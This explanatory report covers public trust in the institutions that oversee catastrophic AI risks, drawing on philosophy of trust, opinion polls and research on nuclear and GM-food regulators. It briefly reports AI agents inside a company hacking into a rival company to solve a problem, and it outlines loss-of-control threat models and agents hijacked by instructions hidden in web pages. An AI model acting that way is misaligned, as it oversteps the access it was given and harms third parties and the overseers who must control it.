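# Public trust in institutional oversight of catastrophic risks from advanced AI

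## What does it mean to trust the institutions that oversee advanced AI?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Policy writers call them frontier developers. Some researchers, including some who work at these companies, think such models could one day help cause deaths on a mass scale or escape human control. Overseers are the bodies that check or constrain AI developers to help prevent this, and they include regulators, government institutes, courts, auditors and the companies' own boards. Few members of the public can check for themselves whether overseers do their job well, so most people have to decide on thin evidence whether to trust them.

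### Trust and trustworthiness

To trust someone is to expect them to do something that matters to you, and to rely on them to do it without checking everything yourself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, the person who trusts accepts some vulnerability and counts on the other party to be both competent and willing. Trust also nearly always concerns a particular matter, which philosophers write as "A trusts B to do X". Someone may trust the tax office to calculate a bill correctly but not to keep their records safe.

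Because trust involves vulnerability, relying on someone while watching them closely may not count as trusting them. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter trust the babysitter. If they put a camera in every room and watch all evening, they still rely on the babysitter, but with enough monitoring, it seems wrong to say they trust the babysitter.

Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would make someone deserve trust in a given matter. People often trust someone who doesn't deserve it, such as a skilled confidence trickster, or fail to trust someone who does, such as an honest official. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, finds it puzzling that so much research, particularly opinion polling, measures trust without considering whether the trusted party deserves it. A poll can show a minister that a regulator is popular, but it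 does little to help a citizen judge whether the regulator is any good.

Warranted trust is trust supported by good evidence that the trusted party is trustworthy in the matter at hand. The evidence does not have to amount to proof. In a lecture on the University of Cambridge website, O'Neill argues that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that some trust will therefore always be misplaced. A patient who checks a surgeon's licence and record has good grounds for trust even if the surgeon later turns out to be a fraud.

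### Boarding an airliner

Most trust in modern life is in people and institutions the truster does not know personally. *AI and Trust* (2023), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, illustrates this with a flight. A passenger cannot judge whether the engines are sound and has usually never met the pilot. Schneier argues that the passenger trusts the airline to provide trained and rested pilots, rather than trusting the pilot personally, and that safety codes also help people board without worrying. Passengers inspect almost nothing themselves and rely on people whose job is to inspect.

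Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust is the kind people have in a friend. It rests on knowing the friend's character and intentions, and is supported by morality and reputation. Social trust lets strangers deal with one another, and rests mainly on laws and on security technologies that constrain behaviour. It scales far better. A friend can carry a parcel across town, but a worldwide delivery service needs a system of rules and routines. Schneier concedes that rules have to ignore most of the context of each case and tend to build in bias. His main worry is that people confuse the two kinds of trust and treat companies as friends, a mistake from which companies profit.

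Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public is in an even weaker position with AI than an ordinary customer. They use a standard model of trust from research on organisations, in which a person forms a belief about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides to accept the risk, acts, and then revises the belief in light of what happened. Members of the public have trouble at every step. They lack the expertise to form the belief and often do not know that they are dealing with an AI system. They cannot assess the risk, so they can hardly decide to accept it. Nor do they act, since people do not adopt AI the way they buy a gadget. They are, as Knowles and Richards put it, subject to AI. Unlike a nervous flyer, who can take the train, they cannot opt out of a pandemic that someone else started with an AI model's help.

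Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can sensibly trust only the wider system that sets and enforces rules for AI companies. They argue that people assume, without auditing the system, that it has its own ways of keeping its members honest, and stop believing this when they see rule-breakers go unpunished.

One objection is that trust in institutions is not trust at all. Schneier describes social trust as no more than reliability and predictability, which many philosophers would call mere reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by whether a failure betrays us or only disappoints us. An alarm clock that fails to ring has not betrayed its owner. Overseers seem to pass Baier's test for trust, because people who learn that a safety agency hid a danger from them do feel betrayed. Karen Jones, whom the Internet Encyclopedia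 of Philosophy quotes in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that only things with wills can be objects of trust, and she counts firms and government bodies among them. Predictability is also too weak a standard for an overseer, since a regulator that always sides with industry is perfectly predictable.

### The AI system, the company and the overseer

In the airliner case nobody confuses the aircraft with the airline, or the airline with the aviation authority. Talk about AI runs the three together all the time. A person can trust or distrust

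- the AI system, to give correct answers or to carry out a task safely;
- the company that builds it, to test it properly and be honest about the results;
- the overseer, to notice when the company falls short and do something about it.

*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of public attitudes to AI, distinguishes between trust in a system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators. It also gives a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask only about "AI". Some people welcome AI because they trust institutions to steer it, while others welcome it because they think existing institutions are corrupt or biased and imagine that machines would be less so. Both groups might tell a pollster that they trust AI, even though they hold opposite views of the institutions that oversee it.

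*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) distinguishes trust in government, in AI companies and in the technology, but its score for trust in government only averages answers to three questions about whether government is competent to manage and regulate AI. A respondent who thought officials were fully capable but controlled by AI companies could still score high.

Politicians use the word "trust" just as loosely. In *The trustification of AI* (2024), Bareis traces the phrase "trustworthy AI" through the European Union's policy papers and finds no definition of trust anywhere in the EU's framework. In 2020 the European Commission wrote that "people should be able to trust" digital technology and proposed an "ecosystem of trust". The AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, attaches the label "trustworthy" to high-risk systems that have passed a conformity assessment, which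 providers sometimes carry out themselves. So a person who trusts a system because of the label is trusting the provider or an outside assessor (an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or audits its practices), along with whoever polices the assessments.

When something goes wrong with AI, it matters who or what failed. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) cites the Dutch tax authorities, who used a self-learning algorithm to spot fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithm was biased against people on lower incomes and ethnic minorities, and its use broke privacy law. One can blame the software, the officials who relied on it, or the government responsible for regulating it. The paper treats these as separate problems of trustworthiness, which may need different and perhaps even incompatible remedies. For example, a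 more accurate algorithm would not have improved the supervision of the tax office.

Schneier focuses almost entirely on the organisations behind AI. He argues that AI systems are not people and that some person or company is always responsible for what they do, so the law should bind the companies and not the software. He added in 2023 that this might not always be true. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, thinks that AI systems already have a form of agency, at least to some extent. Both views leave open the question of who oversees the companies.

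### Who the overseers are

"The authorities" is a loose term for a rather mixed set of bodies:

- regulators, the public agencies that apply the law to an industry;
- government institutes that study and test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute;
- legislatures and their committees;
- courts;
- standards bodies, which write technical rules for an industry;
- auditors and other outside assessors;
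- board committees inside the companies.

Some of the institutions that oversee advanced AI answer to voters, and others answer to shareholders or paying clients. People can trust one of them and not another, so a statement like "people trust the regulation of AI" may obscure a lot of variation in which institutions they trust.

### What they are supposed to prevent

A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or humans losing control of AI systems.

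The first is misuse that kills large numbers of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with help from more than 100 experts worldwide, notes that AI models can provide details about dangerous pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It is hard to assess how much practical difficulties, such as obtaining materials, still hold novices back.

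Loss of control is a different kind of danger because it can happen without anyone intending harm. The report defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This would require three things. The systems would need the capability to undermine human control. They would need a propensity to use it, either because someone directed them to or because their training had given them goals that conflict with what people intended. And people would have to deploy them somewhere with enough access to do damage. According to the report, whose evidence stops at December 2025, the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported that in the summer of 2026 some 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own)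 inside OpenAI hacked into a rival company to solve a problem. That is well short of losing control for good, but people who worry about loss of control had predicted this sort of behaviour.

The third kind is the failure of systems that everyone depends on, such as power grids, financial networks and the large computing centres behind much of the internet. It overlaps with the other two. An AI agent running part of a grid could fail because it made a simple error, because an attacker hijacked it with instructions hidden in a web page, or because it was pursuing the wrong goal.

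People disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and the published estimates are easy to misread because they come from different questions and different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with much higher estimates must have pulled the average up. The audience for a public event on the subject at Harvard, who had chosen to be there, gave a median of around 50% before the event began.

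Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on where one sets the bar for a catastrophe. In a mid-2026 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 70%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that a panel of more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of an event with over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if the world adds no further safeguards.

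Some experts dismiss the extreme scenarios altogether, arguing that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster) gives little credence to the idea that AI may be about to act on motives of its own. It still says that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, and that developers and governments need to account for the real risks. So even someone who finds talk of extinction silly has reason to care whether the overseers are competent.

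### Four ways trust can turn out

Whether people trust an overseer is separate from whether it deserves their trust. Maggetti describes the four possible combinations of trust and trustworthiness for people who deal with AI systems, and the same four apply to people who deal with overseers.

| | The overseer is trustworthy | The overseer is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Well-placed trust: people rely on a body that does its job | Misplaced trust: people relax, and failures go unchecked |
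| **People distrust it** | Misplaced distrust: people resist or ignore a body that would have protected them | Well-placed distrust: people stay alert and press for something better |

Maggetti regards misplaced trust as the dangerous error, the one regulation exists to prevent. Misplaced distrust is also harmful, even though it looks cautious. People who disbelieve a sound warning or vote away a good agency lose protection they already had.

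The grid simplifies in a couple of ways. Trust comes in degrees, and a person can trust a regulator's technical skill while doubting its fairness. Well-placed trust is also not quite the same as warranted trust, which requires evidence that the regulator is good. Someone who trusts a good regulator because they like its logo has been lucky, and would have trusted a bad one with the same logo just as readily.

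People generally know whether they trust an overseer (the row in the table), but they cannot directly see whether it is trustworthy (the column), and trusting it more does not make it more trustworthy. When, and on what evidence, can the public reasonably trust that identified authorities are managing the catastrophic risks of advanced AI?

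## How much does the public trust governments and AI companies with these risks?

Most Americans trust neither their government nor the AI companies to handle AI well. In several Asian countries, large majorities trust the government to regulate AI. These findings come from opinion polls, most of them about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how much people trust these institutions with catastrophic risks.

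### The United States

Americans had limited trust in AI developers well before chatbots became popular. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). University researchers and the US military were the most trusted developers, but only about half the public had confidence in them.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

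Overall confidence changed only slightly between 2024 and 2026, but Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI. The share lacking confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the first survey and Donald Trump, a Republican, during the second, so many respondents asked about "the U.S. government" were probably thinking of whoever runs it. They may also have been judging policy, since Trump has resisted regulation that most Democrats want. Views of companies also split by party. About six in ten people in each party lacked confidence in them in 2024, compared with 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats in 2026.

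Neither major U.S. party has won much trust on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. In that poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May poll of 2,064 adults, in which two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use of AI.

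Public trust in AI companies was also low by September 2026. News of the hacking by OpenAI's agents had come out over the summer, and an Anthropic researcher had just publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% of the 1,277 adults in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 24% of adults had "some" or "a lot of" trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% chose "a lot", and 45% had no trust in them.

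Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast (63% in Pew's February survey and 64% in AP-NORC's September survey). It is less clear what they want done about it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In CBS News' mid-September poll of 2,051 adults (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the US needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China.

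### Why people who doubt the government want it to do more

Many Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively, yet want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. In Pew's survey, conducted over an overlapping period, 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both samples represent the public well, at least 32% of people hold both views.

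People can want more regulation while lacking confidence in the regulator, since one reason to lack confidence is that it has not regulated much. The party figures fit this explanation. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to doubt the government (74% against 61%) and also more likely to say it had done too little (77% against 53%). If doubt came mainly from a dislike of regulation, the party with more doubters should be less likely to say the government had done too little. A science teacher in Utah complained to the Associated Press, in an article the Los Angeles Times ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, that the president was letting companies do whatever they wanted, but she did not expect the Democrats to do better.

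People may also be comparing the government with the companies. Someone who doubts the government's competence can still prefer it to companies regulating themselves. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 49% said the government should have the final say when the two disagree about safety, 16% said the companies should, and the rest were unsure. Asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

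Another possibility is that people want regulation from someone other than the current government. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports on a national survey from August and September 2025 that asked 2,036 people how much they trusted various groups to make sure that AI is developed "with proper guardrails". Independent subject matter experts ranked highest at 56%, compared with 42% for federal agencies and 35% for elected officials in Washington. In Fathom's focus groups, people complained that the federal government was slow and that legislators were not AI experts, problems that giving the same officials more powers would not solve.

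Fathom advocates independent verification of AI systems, so it has a stake in this result. It also described the option in terms few people object to, as "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest". The question did not mention who would appoint or pay these experts.

### How wording changes the answer

Fathom also found that 50% of people trusted technology companies that develop AI, about twice the share who trusted AI companies' leaders in Quinnipiac's poll. The answer scales were too similar to explain the gap, but Fathom asked about trusting companies with a particular task, whereas Quinnipiac asked about their leaders and named no task. Fathom's poll also came a year earlier, before the alarming news of summer 2026. These two polls alone can't show how much of the difference comes from wording and how much from events.

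Two surveys from spring 2025 are closer in time but still produced different results. Both appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data on AI. Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 31% of Americans did. In Pew's survey, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. People may take "the United States" to mean something broader and less partisan than "the government", although differences in the two firms' samples and methods could also explain some of the gap.

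| Poll | Whom Americans judged | On what | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, March–April 2025, in Stanford HAI | Their government | Regulating AI responsibly | 31% |
| Pew, spring 2025, in Stanford HAI | The United States | Regulating AI effectively | 44% |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Federal agencies | Ensuring proper guardrails | 42% |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Technology companies developing AI | Ensuring proper guardrails | 50% |
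| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | No task named | 24% |

The format of a question can matter even more than its wording. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 US adults in May 2026 that gave people lists of statements about AI companies. 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, so most respondents endorsed neither statement. Likewise, 31% agreed that the companies were moving too fast, about half the share who say AI is advancing too quickly when Pew asks about that alone. People given a long list probably mark a few items that stand out to them, so the share who mark an item tends to understate how many would agree with it if asked directly.

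Whether people rate governments or companies higher depends on the question. Companies usually come out slightly ahead in polls that ask how well each will behave, including Fathom's and Pew's. In Morning Consult's survey, the share who didn't trust AI companies to use AI responsibly exceeded the share who did by 14 points. For the federal government, the gap was 28 points. But when Verasight asked who should decide in a dispute about safety, respondents chose the government over companies by three to one. People seem to think fairly poorly of both but still clearly prefer that the government be in charge.

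Support for regulation also depends on the alternative the question offers. In an Ipsos survey for Google across 21 countries, 58% of people preferred advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI, and 41% preferred protecting industries through regulation. We can learn little about support for safety rules from this result, because the question presented regulation as a way to protect businesses. In a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, also in Stanford HAI's compilation, 41% of Americans said federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Support for more regulation looks much weaker there than in Annenberg's survey, but people who expect the government to overreach in future can still think it has done too little so far.

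Most people still favour AI safety measures when asked about trade-offs. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. These answers are stronger evidence of support than answers about unspecified "guardrails", though nobody in either poll had to give anything up.

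### Trust in other countries

An Ipsos survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). It was 39% in Great Britain, 42% in France and 49% in Germany. Trust was highest in Southeast Asia, at 70% in Thailand, 73% in Malaysia, 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore.

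Pew's survey of 25 countries that spring found a similar average but different results for some countries. According to in.gr's *Δεν εμπιστεύονται το κράτος οι Έλληνες για τη ρύθμιση της AI* (2026), an average of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. About two-thirds or more trusted theirs in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, where Ipsos had found just under half.

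In Latin America the gap runs in the opposite direction. Ipsos found that 67% of Chileans, 66% of Colombians and 61% of Peruvians trusted their governments on AI. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), which covers 12 countries in early 2026, reports that roughly four in ten or fewer in each of these three countries trusted their own country to regulate it. Asking about a "country" rather than a "government" can't explain both gaps, since it would have to raise trust in Germany and lower it in Chile. Opinion may have shifted over the year, and the samples may differ too. Stanford HAI warns, in discussing another survey, that online polls in emerging economies can over-represent younger, urban and more educated people. A country's exact place in either ranking therefore deserves little weight.

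Pew also asked whether people trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, the median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. In the 12 countries surveyed in 2026, the figures were 43% for China, 35% for the US and 34% for the EU. The change in ranking may reflect the different set of countries rather than a shift in opinion. Most of the countries in the 2026 survey were middle-income, and Pew notes that people in such countries tend to view China more favourably than people in rich ones do.

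European polling from autumn 2026 covers fear of AI more than trust. Public First surveyed over 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries for Politico in mid-September. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for pausing further AI development ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that about 53% of British and Canadian adults would accept their country falling behind in exchange for safer AI. The French were almost evenly divided, with 43% willing and 40% unwilling.

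The same poll did ask the French whether AI company employees who warn of extinction are sincere. About half (49%) thought these employees believe in the danger, while a quarter thought the warnings were a marketing ploy to make the products look powerful. People can believe the employees are sincere without trusting their employers, and some of those employees are warning about the companies they work for.

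### What does high trust measure?

A figure like Singapore's 81% could reflect good performance, since people who think their government has long run things well may reasonably expect it to cope with AI too. But this would mostly be evidence of general competence, because no government has much of a record on catastrophic AI risks. The rankings also don't obviously match countries' efforts on AI safety. Great Britain, home of the UK AI Security Institute, is near the bottom of the Ipsos list.

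There is better evidence that people's trust in AI regulation comes from their other attitudes. In most of the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, in.gr reports, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. People who felt more excited than worried about AI were also more likely to do so in 19 of the 25 countries, and in Greece the gap between them and the worried was 35 percentage points. Views of foreign regulators follow much the same pattern. Few Peruvians are likely to have studied Chinese AI regulation, but Pew found that 57% of those with a favourable opinion of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable one.

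OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people's optimism about governments' own use of AI is more closely related to their individual trust in public institutions than to their country's overall level of trust. Using AI is different from overseeing its developers, but habitual trust in institutions could plausibly affect opinions of both.

Reluctance to criticise the government is harder to measure. Where criticism can bring trouble, some people will give a pollster the safe answer. Researchers can estimate how common this is by giving people a list of statements and asking only how many they agree with, so that nobody has to reveal a view on the sensitive one. Ipsos and Pew asked directly, so their results may include an unknown number of safe answers. This is a reason to be careful with very high figures from countries with little political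 freedom, but not to assume that everyone there is pretending.

Low trust figures can also mislead, because some people have no opinion. Pew Research Center found that 76% of Sri Lankans who had heard a lot about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of those who had heard less. In most places with this pattern, people who had heard less were also more likely to say they were unsure. A poll that reports only the share who trust a regulator doesn't separate people who are unsure from those who distrust it.

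### Trust where catastrophes are concerned

Some polls cover catastrophe, but they mainly measure how worried people are. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More of them feared people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Among Americans in the Public First survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

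Those figures, too, depend on how pollsters ask. When Morning Consult gave people a list of complaints about AI companies in May, only 20% agreed that there was a real risk of the companies' products ending human civilisation. Public concern may well have grown over the summer, but the list format probably explains part of the difference. Someone might also answer "somewhat concerned" about a danger they consider very unlikely.

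The trust questions, by contrast, use words such as "effectively", "responsibly" and "appropriately". People answering them may be thinking about deepfakes, jobs or children's homework, and may not extend their trust on those matters to engineered pandemics. The Reuters/Ipsos question about preventing "serious harm to society" comes closer, but it is about companies and doesn't define the harm. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but that finding doesn't show whether they expect the government to do so.

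None of these results is about a specialist body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and many people may not know enough to judge one. When Verasight asked Americans whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular AI model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

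## What leads people to trust or distrust a risk regulator?

Much of what we know about trust in risk regulators comes from disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food. Researchers who studied these disputes found that bad news usually affects trust more than good news, but also that people interpret both in light of what they already think. The evidence about AI is newer and almost entirely correlational.

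### Bad news and good news

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that fights over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He thought that social and technological changes that steadily destroy trust make these fights worse. His asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create.

Slovic and colleagues gave people 45 made-up news items about a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, describe a reanalysis of the answers, which ran from -7 to +7. On average, a bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and a good item raised it by 3.07.

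Falsified records and drunk employees lowered trust in the plant the most. Cover-ups and lies to the government also lowered it a lot, while a serious accident that the plant brought under control was among the events that lowered it least. A local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust the most. Learning that there was no evidence of the plant withholding information raised it very little.

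Slovic thought people give bad news more attention and weight than good news. That may be a bias, but it can also be a sensible way to treat evidence. Suppose 95% of well-run plants have an evacuation plan, and so do 80% of badly run ones. Learning that a plant has a plan should then barely change anyone's opinion of it. But if 1% of well-run plants falsify records and 20% of badly run ones do, learning that a plant has falsified records should raise the odds that it is badly run twentyfold. People who lose trust quickly after a cover-up may therefore be drawing the right conclusion.

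The size of the gap also depends on which items the researchers chose, since "records were falsified" is more extreme than "good records are kept". And participants were predicting how they would react to imaginary news, which people may not be very good at.

Good news seems to raise trust more when it describes a policy than when it describes a single event. Eiser and White report a small follow-up study, using a scale from -3 to +3, in which a good policy at a nuclear plant raised trust by 1.69 points on average and a single good event raised it by only 0.83. Bad policies lowered trust by 1.68, about as much as good policies raised it. Eiser and White explain that a policy covers many occasions and so reveals more about an organisation than one event can. They advise policymakers who want trust to adopt policies that constrain behaviour over time, instead of advertising individual successes.

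Some mistakes also damage trust less than others. A false alarm, unlike a missed threat, at least shows that someone was watching for danger. Eiser and White argue that people distinguish between these errors and that a false alarm can increase trust.

### What people already believe

Most people in Slovic's study probably already disliked nuclear power. Bad news about a nuclear plant therefore also fitted their opinions, so it is hard to tell whether it had a strong effect because it was bad or because it matched what they already thought.

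In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tried to separate the two explanations by surveying 396 people in Britain about GM food. Overall, bad news again had more effect on trust than good news. But people with clear views for or against GM food interpreted events in line with those views. The asymmetry persisted among people in the middle, who had no strong opinion for the bad news to confirm. This suggests that both explanations are partly right.

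Eiser and White describe a more direct test, in which researchers told participants that the same six good and six bad events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. The bad events affected trust more than the good events did for nuclear power, but less for pharmaceuticals.

Two surveys in Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues' *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's reactions to news about the nuclear industry and the food supply depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry or the food supply.

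Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to new plants and to an existing one about 16 kilometres away. But the shift was modest, even though Chernobyl was the worst nuclear accident in history, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. This is only rough evidence about trust in regulators, because the survey measured attitudes to nuclear power itself, and Chernobyl was in another country, under a different regulator.

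If people respond this way, trust and distrust are both harder to change than the asymmetry principle implies. People will discount the successes of a widely distrusted regulator. A widely trusted regulator will keep some trust even when it fails, and that protection is dangerous for the public. Most people have weaker opinions about AI overseers than about nuclear power, so they may be closer to the undecided group in the GM survey, who still gave bad news more weight.

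### Trusting and sceptical at once

Poortinga and Pidgeon's 2003 study of trust in government regulation found that a single scale from distrust to trust, which polls often use, does not fully capture trust. The study used data from the *UEA-MORI Risk Survey, 2002* to compare five risks: climate change, radiation from mobile phones, radioactive waste, GM food and genetic testing. According to Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low*, interviewers for that survey questioned 1,547 people across Great Britain in their homes, and about 300 answered the detailed questions on each risk.

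Poortinga and Pidgeon used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. This revealed two dimensions. The first was general trust, which covered whether the government was competent, caring, fair and open. People who rated it well on one of these qualities tended to rate it well on the others. The second was scepticism about how risk policies come about and how the government carries them out. The same two dimensions appeared for all five risks.

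Trust and scepticism were independent, so a person could score high on both. People with high trust and low scepticism accept what the government does, while those with low trust and high scepticism reject it. People high on both rely on the regulator but keep asking questions. Poortinga and Pidgeon suggest that a society may often work better with critical but involved citizens than with fully trusting ones.

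This combination is known as critical trust. Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues (2004), in *Critical trust*, developed the idea from 30 focus groups about British safety regulators. One of those regulators, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), funded the study. Participants criticized the HSE without rejecting it. Some thought it was petty, too slow to act before something went wrong, or short of money. Asked what it should do more of, they wanted it to have more resources, make more public announcements and carry out random inspections every year, and they wanted larger fines for richer companies. These are mostly requests for a stronger regulator. Similarly, Americans who doubt their government on AI still want it to do more.

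Focus group participants saw the Railways Inspectorate as quite separate from the HSE, although the two were institutionally related, and trusted them in very different ways. Walls and colleagues concluded that people with little direct knowledge of a regulator form a view of it from what they think its job is, the structure it works within and the kind of risk it handles. The railways had gone through a messy privatisation in the 1990s, so people judging the Inspectorate were thinking about much more than its inspections. People could likewise trust or distrust an AI safety institute because of the government that runs it or the industry it tests.

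The relationship between scepticism and trust can differ by social group. In *Social Divisions of Trust*, Taylor-Gooby examined attitudes around GM Nation?, a large public consultation on GM crops that the British government held in 2002 and 2003. Greater scepticism tended to go with lower trust among more privileged people, but with higher trust among working-class and less educated people. An average across the population would hide both patterns. These correlations don't explain why the groups differ.

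### Shared values and past performance

People may rely on a regulator because it seems to share their values or because it has done its job well before. The psychologists Michael Siegrist, Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher call the first kind of reliance "trust" and the second "confidence". In a survey of Swiss citizens about electromagnetic fields, published in 2003, both were associated with a greater willingness to cooperate.

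People can judge a regulator's competence and its values differently. A voter may think a regulator has the right priorities but is incompetent, or that it is very capable but works for the wrong people. To judge competence, people can look at past inspections, accidents and warnings, which outsiders can check, at least in principle. Values are harder to observe, so people often infer them from cues such as who appointed the regulator or which party its head belongs to.

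People use those cues partly because they save effort. Taylor-Gooby cites work by Cvetkovich and Earle, who argue that most people find complex risks too difficult and tiresome to analyse, so they rely on a general sense of sympathy with an institution. This would help explain why American Democrats and Republicans swapped places in their confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI after the presidency changed hands.

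People do notice how well institutions perform when they can judge it. Taylor-Gooby recounts Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after radioactive fallout from Chernobyl reached their land. Government scientists' wrong predictions about the contamination were very costly for the farmers. The scientists also made basic errors in their experiments because they didn't understand sheep behaviour or local conditions. The farmers justifiably became thoroughly sceptical of them.

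Some evidence suggests that everyday performance matters too. In the OECD's analysis, satisfaction with administrative services is associated with trust in the civil service that is 5.4 percentage points higher. Believing that the political system gives people like oneself a say is associated with trust in the national government that is a little over 3 points higher. Neither association establishes causation. For example, people who already trust the civil service may judge its services more kindly.

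Unlike the farmers, most people cannot tell whether an evaluation of a catastrophic AI risk, such as a model's ability to help make a pathogen, was done well. Their trust is therefore likely to depend on values and on the reputation of government in general.

### Does trust make people accept a technology?

Governments often hope that trust in a regulator will lead people to accept the technology it regulates. People who trust regulators do tend to see less risk and to accept more of it, but this correlation has at least two possible explanations. Trust in the food regulator might lead someone to conclude that GM food is safe, and so to accept it. Or someone might already dislike GM food, and so distrust whoever allows it on sale.

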